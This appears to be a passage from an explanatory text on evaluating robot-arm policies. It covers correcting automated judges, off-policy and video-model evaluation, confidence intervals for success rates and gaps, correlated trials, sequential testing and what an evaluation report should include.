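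For example, suppose the judge accepts 575 of 1,000 attempts with new cups. In a random sample of 100 of these attempts, the judge accepts 58 and people accept 50. The judge's rate is 8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 57.5% − 8% = 49.5%. This works without knowing s and c, provided the sample is random and the people are right. If the testers choose only the attempts that look doubtful, the correction will be wrong.

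### Estimating success from recorded attempts

Researchers have also tried to evaluate policies without running them, for example by using recordings of other policies or of people operating the robot. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), Irpan and colleagues ranked grasping policies by how well each policy's value estimates separated actions that could still lead to success from those that could not. The method does not estimate a policy's success rate.

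Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, estimate the success rate itself. They train a critic, Q, to predict the chance that the policy under test will eventually succeed after a given first action. The recordings supply what happened after each action:

1. For the last action in a recording, the correct value of Q is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A vision-language model can supply this label.
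2. For any earlier action, the target is Q's own estimate at the next recorded moment, assuming that the robot does there what the tested policy would do.
3. After many rounds of training, the method averages Q over the starting images to get the estimated success rate.

Suppose a recording shows a robot arm that has just reached a cup. If the tested policy would close the gripper here, and doing so usually led to success in the recordings, Q gives the moment a high value. If the policy would instead do something that no recording contains, the value Q gives is a guess.

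Deng and colleagues compared the estimates with trials of three policies on a real arm that stacked coloured blocks. None of the recordings came from these policies. Their true success rates were 33.0%, 58.5% and 81.0%. The estimates had an average error of 7.5% of the true rate and a correlation of 0.90 with the true rates. They were more accurate than estimates from three video-based evaluators, even though the judge labelled only 83.3% of the recordings correctly. However, the trials used the same stacking tasks as the recordings, so the comparison does not test new situations.

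A simulated experiment came closer. The recordings came from three environments, and the tested policy had to complete chains of five tasks in a fourth. The method estimated a 95% success rate on the first task, compared with a true rate of 96%. For completing all five in a row, it estimated 54%, compared with a true rate of 76%. Deng and colleagues say their study does not establish whether the method can rank policies on tasks missing from the recordings. For the cup arm, the safest use would be to record people operating it with the new cups, including some failed attempts, then reuse those recordings for every version of the policy.

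*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) uses recordings only to choose which checkpoints to give a real test. At each moment of a successful recording, it compares the recorded movement with the one the policy would make. The allowed difference depends on how much recorded movements vary in similar situations, so it is small for placing an object and large for moving through empty space. The policy's movement scores 1 if it is within this tolerance and less if it is outside it.

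The method then multiplies together all the scores up to each moment and averages these running products. If four moments score 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, the running products are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average is 0.75. If the 0.5 comes first, every product is 0.5 and so is the average. An early mistake lowers the average more because the robot may never reach the later part of the recording.

In one simulated task, Kim and colleagues disturbed a policy in two ways that changed its average prediction error by almost the same amount. Spreading small errors over the whole task lowered success by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%. Larger errors at critical moments lowered success by 40 points and the score by 53%.

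Across eight simulated tasks, the rank correlation between RACE scores and success rates was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for ranking by the usual loss on held-out demonstrations. The best of 12 checkpoints was among RACE's top three 75% of the time. The researchers also ran 1,800 trials on a real arm. For each of two kinds of policy and three tasks, they tested ten checkpoints 30 times each. RACE's rankings generally agreed with real success, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on a task with an apple. The demonstrations and trials covered the same tasks, so these results do not show that RACE can choose the checkpoint that generalises best.

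RACE would also need to be used carefully with reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues tested policies that had learned from demonstrations. A policy that learns a better grip through trial and error might get a low score because it moves differently from the demonstrator.

### Running the policy in a video model

A video model can show a policy situations that nobody has recorded. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, on recordings of two-armed robots. Given the current images from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, the model predicts the next images. The policy receives these as if they came from real cameras and chooses its next movements. This repeats for eight seconds, and a person judges from the video whether the attempt succeeded.

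The researchers created new situations by changing the first frame with an image-editing model. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo filled in the matching views from the other cameras. The team then built the edited scenes with real objects and ran five policies in them.

The tests of the video model give much stronger evidence about new situations than the real-robot checks of RoboFQE and RACE. For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce success the least, a new background more and new objects to handle the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though this covers only a few kinds of change. The model also ranked different policies well when the background or surrounding objects changed. Every policy did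 badly with new objects to handle, which made the policies harder to rank.

The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so testers should not use them directly to decide whether a robot is good enough. The model also made errors with contact and small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Such an error could make a good grip fail or a bad one succeed in the video, and a judge watching it would have no way to know.

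Longer tasks are even harder to predict, because each predicted image builds on earlier predictions. Deng and colleagues tested three other video models on their chains of five simulated tasks. In the simulator, the policy completed an average of 4.32 tasks in a row, but the best video model predicted 1.59. They did not include the Veo system, whose own tests lasted only eight seconds.

The videos can still help testers decide what to try on the real robot. When Choromanski and colleagues told a simulated robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana instead. Testers who saw this could give the real robot the same choice and check whether it made the same mistake.

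Researchers can also combine many attempts generated by a video model with a few real ones, correcting the video model's success rate in the same way as a judge's. Suppose the video model predicts 40% success over 1,000 scenes. If the real arm is tested on a random sample of those scenes and succeeds 15 percentage points more often than predicted, the corrected estimate is 55%. Deng and colleagues describe work by Badithela and colleagues that uses a similar correction method, *prediction-powered inference*, to combine imperfect simulators with limited real data. The real trials must include the new cups, because a correction measured only with familiar cups may not apply to new ones.

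## How many trials, and what difference counts

Even if the judge scores every attempt correctly, chance affects the number of successes. A frozen policy that lifts new cups 80% of the time might succeed in 44 of 50 attempts in one test and 36 of 50 in another. Before testers draw conclusions about the policy, they have to work out which true success rates could plausibly have produced their count.

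### The range behind a percentage

Suppose the arm lifts new cups in 63 of 70 attempts, or 90%. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. According to NVIDIA, the interval for this result runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. An arm that fails anywhere from one time in 24 to one time in five could therefore have produced this score. If the arm scored 90% over 1,030 attempts, the interval would shrink to 88.0% to 91.8%.

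A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate p that is close enough to the observed rate p̂ to be a plausible explanation for it, which means that

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √[p(1 − p) / n]

where n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two ends:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Attempts | Half succeed | 90% succeed | All succeed |
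|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 60% to 98% | 72% to 100% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 79% to 96% | 93% to 100% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% | 96% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 88% to 92% | 99.6% to 100% |

The top row matters most because many robot tests have only ten trials per task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up robot training, includes the full list of intervals for ten trials beside its results. An arm that succeeds in all ten trials could still fail more than a quarter of the time in the long run. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many trials.

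Some researchers prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. After s successes in n attempts, the success rate has a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) plots this distribution for each policy so that readers can see how much the distributions overlap.

### Working out the generalisation gap

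Suppose a robot arm with a frozen policy succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts in training situations and 36 of 50 in new ones. The estimated gap is 96% − 72% = 24 percentage points. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method gives a confidence interval for this gap by combining the Wilson intervals for the two separate rates (Mohammed, 2026, *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*). *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) reports that Newcombe reviewed 11 methods and that his own did well on the same criteria.

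| Situations | Observed rate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 96.0% | 86.5% | 98.9% |
| New | 72.0% | 58.3% | 82.5% |

The true gap would be smaller than 24 points if the arm had been lucky in training situations and unlucky in new ones. The lower end of the gap therefore uses the distance from 96.0 down to 86.5 and the distance from 72.0 up to 82.5:

24 − √(9.5² + 10.5²) ≈ 24 − 14.2 = 9.8

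The upper end uses the other two distances:

24 + √(2.9² + 13.7²) ≈ 24 + 14.0 = 38.0

The interval for the difference is about 10 to 38 points. Subtracting the ends of the two rates' separate intervals would give 4 to 41, which is too wide because both rates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

Since the interval excludes zero, the testers have good evidence that the arm does worse in new situations. They know much less about the size of the drop, which matters because a café might accept a 10-point drop but reject a 38-point one.

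Smaller differences take many more attempts to detect. If the true success rates are 90% and 70%, testers need about 62 attempts in each set of situations to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For 90% and 80% they need about 200, and for 90% and 85% nearly 700. *RoboLab* (2026), the paper on NVIDIA's benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts per task to tell apart policies that differ by less than 10 percentage points. Even with 100 attempts each, a test would detect the difference between 90% and 80% only about half the time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an audit that found many reported improvements on the LIBERO benchmark were not statistically significant.

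### Fifty attempts with ten cups

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. They are not independent if the 50 attempts with new cups were ten cups tried five times each. An arm that cannot grip a particular tumbler will probably drop it all five times, and the last four drops add little information.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. Each policy made two attempts from each of ten starting arrangements. The first policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and its two attempts had different outcomes in three arrangements. The second succeeded in 14 of 20. It failed both times in three arrangements and succeeded both times in the other seven, so one attempt per arrangement would have given the same 70% success rate.

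The *within-situation correlation*, ρ, measures this effect. It is 0 when attempts in the same situation are no more alike than attempts in different ones, and 1 when they always agree. From the energy-bar counts it works out at about 0.4 for the first policy and 1 for the second. If each situation gets m attempts, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent attempts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula for people's ratings of AI systems. Dividing by this factor gives

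effective attempts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For ten cups tried five times each, with ρ = 0.5, that is 50 / 3, or about 17.

| How the 50 attempts are divided | Effective attempts if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 50 cups, once each | 50 |
| 25 cups, twice each | 33 |
| 10 cups, 5 times each | 17 |
| 5 cups, 10 times each | 9 |
| 1 cup, 50 times | 2 |

With ten cups and ρ = 0.5, even a million attempts would be worth only 20 independent ones.

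If each set of 50 attempts in the worked example came from ten situations tried five times each, with ρ = 0.5, the formulas should use 17 in place of 50. The interval for the gap then widens from between 10 and 38 points to between about −2 and 48, so the same counts are no longer convincing evidence of a gap. This adjustment is approximate, because ten situations are too few to estimate ρ well.

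Testers with a fixed number of attempts should therefore test as many situations as they can. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for tests of AI agents, where more tasks with fewer trials each minimise the variance. A few repeats are still useful because they show whether the arm always fails with a particular cup or only sometimes.

What counts as a situation depends on the claim. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 trials per task on two held-out robots. That is a large sample for estimating how often those two robots succeed, but a sample of only two for the claim that the policy works on other robots of the same model. Similarly, a benchmark's average over many tasks may have a narrow uncertainty interval, but to predict success on a new task, testers have to count each task as one observation.

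One attempt can also affect later ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, does not reset the scene between jobs, so a part that the robot misplaces may spoil the next job as well. It advises testers to treat the whole run as the unit of evidence or to account for the dependence between jobs.

### Training the arm again

An interval for one frozen policy does not account for variation between training runs. If the team repeated the training with different random numbers, it would get a different policy, perhaps one that grips tumblers better. This variation matters to anyone who wants to know whether the training method produces policies that generalise, though not to a canteen buying the policy the team tested.

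Suppose the team trains five policies in the same way and tests each once on the same 50 new cups. They lift 36, 29, 41, 33 and 36 cups, which is 72%, 58%, 82%, 66% and 72%. The average is 70%, and the standard deviation, s, is 8.8 points. With R training runs, the interval for the method's average success rate on these cups is

average ± t × s / √R

where t is 2.78 for five runs. This gives 70 ± 11, or 59% to 81%. Pooling the results as 175 successes in 250 independent attempts would give 64% to 75%, which is about half as wide and ignores the differences between runs. Testing more cups would not remove those differences. The team would have to train more policies, which is expensive on real robots, so many papers report only one run.

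### Which comparison does the claim need?

"The arm generalises" could mean that it works well enough in new situations, that training improved its performance there, or that training did no harm there. The gap between its success on training tasks and its success in new situations does not establish any of these.

The claim that the arm works in new situations needs a success rate and a standard to compare it with. If a canteen requires 80%, a result of 36 successes in 50 attempts leaves it unclear whether the arm meets that standard, because the interval runs from 58% to 83%. The arm would have to succeed in at least 46 of 50 attempts for the whole interval to be above 80%.

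Showing that training helped requires testing the base policy in the same new situations. Suppose both policies try the same 50 new cups once each. Both lift the same 24 cups and drop the same 12. The trained policy alone lifts another 12, and the base policy alone lifts the remaining two, so the totals are 36 and 26. Only the 14 cups on which the results differ help show which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, each of those cups would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time. Pairing the attempts usually gives a stronger test than comparing the totals, because easy and hard cups affect both policies alike.

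In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy gained 19 points at packaging phones after training with 96 robots, with an uncertainty interval of about 12 to 27 points if the trials were independent. But after training with only eight robots, it did worse than the starting policy at both phone packaging and stool assembly.

Finding no significant difference does not show that nothing was lost. If the base policy succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts and the trained policy in 8 of 10, the difference is far from significant, but the results are compatible with a loss of 42 percentage points. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is about as good as the standard one. They use a *non-inferiority test*, which requires them to fix the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before they see the data. *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority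 Confirmatory Trials* (2022) compares several methods for this test, including Newcombe's.

The flower-arranging results in the fleet study show how this would work. The robot succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts before fleet training and 119 of 120 after it. The interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 5. If the team had set a margin of 5 points in advance, it could have claimed that fleet training did no unacceptable harm to this skill. The margin should depend on how the robot will be used. In a canteen where the arm lifts 1,000 cups a day, a 5-point loss would mean 50 more failures a day.

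A small gap between success rates in training and new situations is weak evidence that a policy generalises when both rates are low, as they are for a policy that moves at random. If an arm succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts in training situations and 2 of 50 in new ones, the gap is 2 percentage points, but it could not have exceeded 6 even if every new attempt had failed. An arm with true success rates of 6% in training situations and 1% in new ones succeeds only one sixth as often in the new ones, yet the gap is just 5 points.

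### Stopping when the answer is clear

Running a fixed number of trials wastes time if one policy is obviously better. But repeating an ordinary significance test as results come in, and stopping as soon as it shows a difference, raises the chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, testers have about a 19% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies.

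A *sequential test* allows for repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce one called N-SCORE. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the new policy is better than the old one:

1. Before each round, the test chooses a stake, ξ, between 0 and 1, using only the results of earlier rounds.
2. The testers run each policy once and give each attempt a score from 0 to 1. The new policy's score is r₁ and the old one's is r₀.
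3. The test multiplies the gambler's money, X, by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).
4. If X reaches 20, the testers stop and declare the new policy better. Otherwise they continue up to a maximum set in advance.

If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the testers look.

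Suppose the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the stake stays at 0.5. When only the new policy succeeds, X grows by half. When only the old one does, X halves, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 25.6 and end the test. With one loss, it takes ten wins. A win and a loss together multiply X by 0.75, so N-SCORE lowers the stake when results are mixed.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to recorded trials of two kinds of policy on five simulated and five real tasks. The table shows the total number of attempts needed. The middle column gives the totals for STEP, an earlier sequential test for success and failure.

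| | Fixed plan | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The reported saving of up to 70% comes from the simulated tasks, and on real robots the saving was 43%. Both figures depend on the size of the fixed plan, which for the real robots was an arbitrary 50 attempts per policy and task. An older general-purpose method needed 604 and 260 attempts with the same partial-credit scores, so much of the saving came from partial credit rather than from N-SCORE itself. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on some harder comparisons, including one between two algorithms on a simulated balancing task, where it needed 267 rounds and the older method needed 677.

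Partial credit also changes what the test measures, since an arm that always grips the cup but never lifts it can score higher than one that sometimes lifts it. Testers who care about whether the arm lifts the cup should compare only full successes, even though this takes longer.

The 5% guarantee requires scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, and rounds that are independent and come from the same conditions. Five rounds with the same tumbler break the second requirement. The testers can avoid this by using a new situation for each round, or by averaging each policy's attempts in a situation and treating the two averages as one round.

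The guarantee limits how often the test will approve a policy that is no better. Snyder and colleagues' proof establishes this limit, but their theorem is worded as a limit on the share of approved policies that are no better, which can be much higher. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes, of which ten are real improvements, and the test detects eight of those. It could also approve 5% of the other 90, or four or five changes, so about a third of the approved changes would not be improvements.

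Testing many kinds of situation creates a similar problem. The plan for the cup-picking arm had ten cells. If training had done no harm anywhere and the results were independent, testing each cell for a loss at the 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each cell at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance below 5%. In N-SCORE, that means waiting for X to reach 200.

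Early stopping works well for testing which policy is better, or whether one policy does worse in new situations than in training ones. It is less suitable for estimating a success rate or the size of a gap, because the test tends to stop when the difference happens to look large. For these estimates, testers should use a fixed number of attempts or a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remains valid however often they check the results.

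### What to report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the success rule, the number of attempts in each condition, the timing of the tests, the starting conditions and their relation to training, a statistical analysis, and a description of the failures. In their energy-bar example, the two policies had almost the same success rate but failed differently. When the first failed, it was usually because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked the bar up every time and failed only afterwards, by moving away from the tray or putting the bar somewhere else.

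Their work also shows why a report should say when the trials were run. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After the researchers reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed in all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If they had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they could have mistaken the effect of the changed room for a difference between the policies.

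The exact software belongs on the list too, because control settings affect the score and a paper's description can differ from its released code. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) compared papers on robot hands with their released code and found eight cases in which the two gave different values. In one, the paper describes a reward that penalises errors in an object's rotation, but the released code sets that error to zero. The success rule checked only the object's position, so the success rate would not have revealed the difference.

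For the cup-picking arm, a full report could fit in one table:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Success rule and judge | Holds the cup 10 cm up for three seconds; two people score recordings without knowing the policy, and agree on 49 of 50 |
| Situations | 50 new cups, once each, with photographs; none appeared in training or development |
| Counts | 48 of 50 in training situations, 36 of 50 with new cups |
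| Intervals | 87% to 99% and 58% to 83% (Wilson); gap of 10 to 38 points (Newcombe) |
| Base policy | 26 of 50 with the same new cups; 12 cups lifted only by the trained policy, 2 only by the base policy |
| Claim and standard | Training helped with new cups; the canteen's 80% requirement is not yet shown |
| Number of attempts | Fixed at 50 before the test, with no early stopping |
| Training runs | One, so the result applies to this policy and not to the method |
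| Checkpoint | The last one, as decided before training |
| Timing | Both policies in random order over two days, on one arm |
| Failures | 9 slipped from the grip, 3 knocked over, 2 never reached |
| Software | Versions of the policy, controller and training code, with the settings used |
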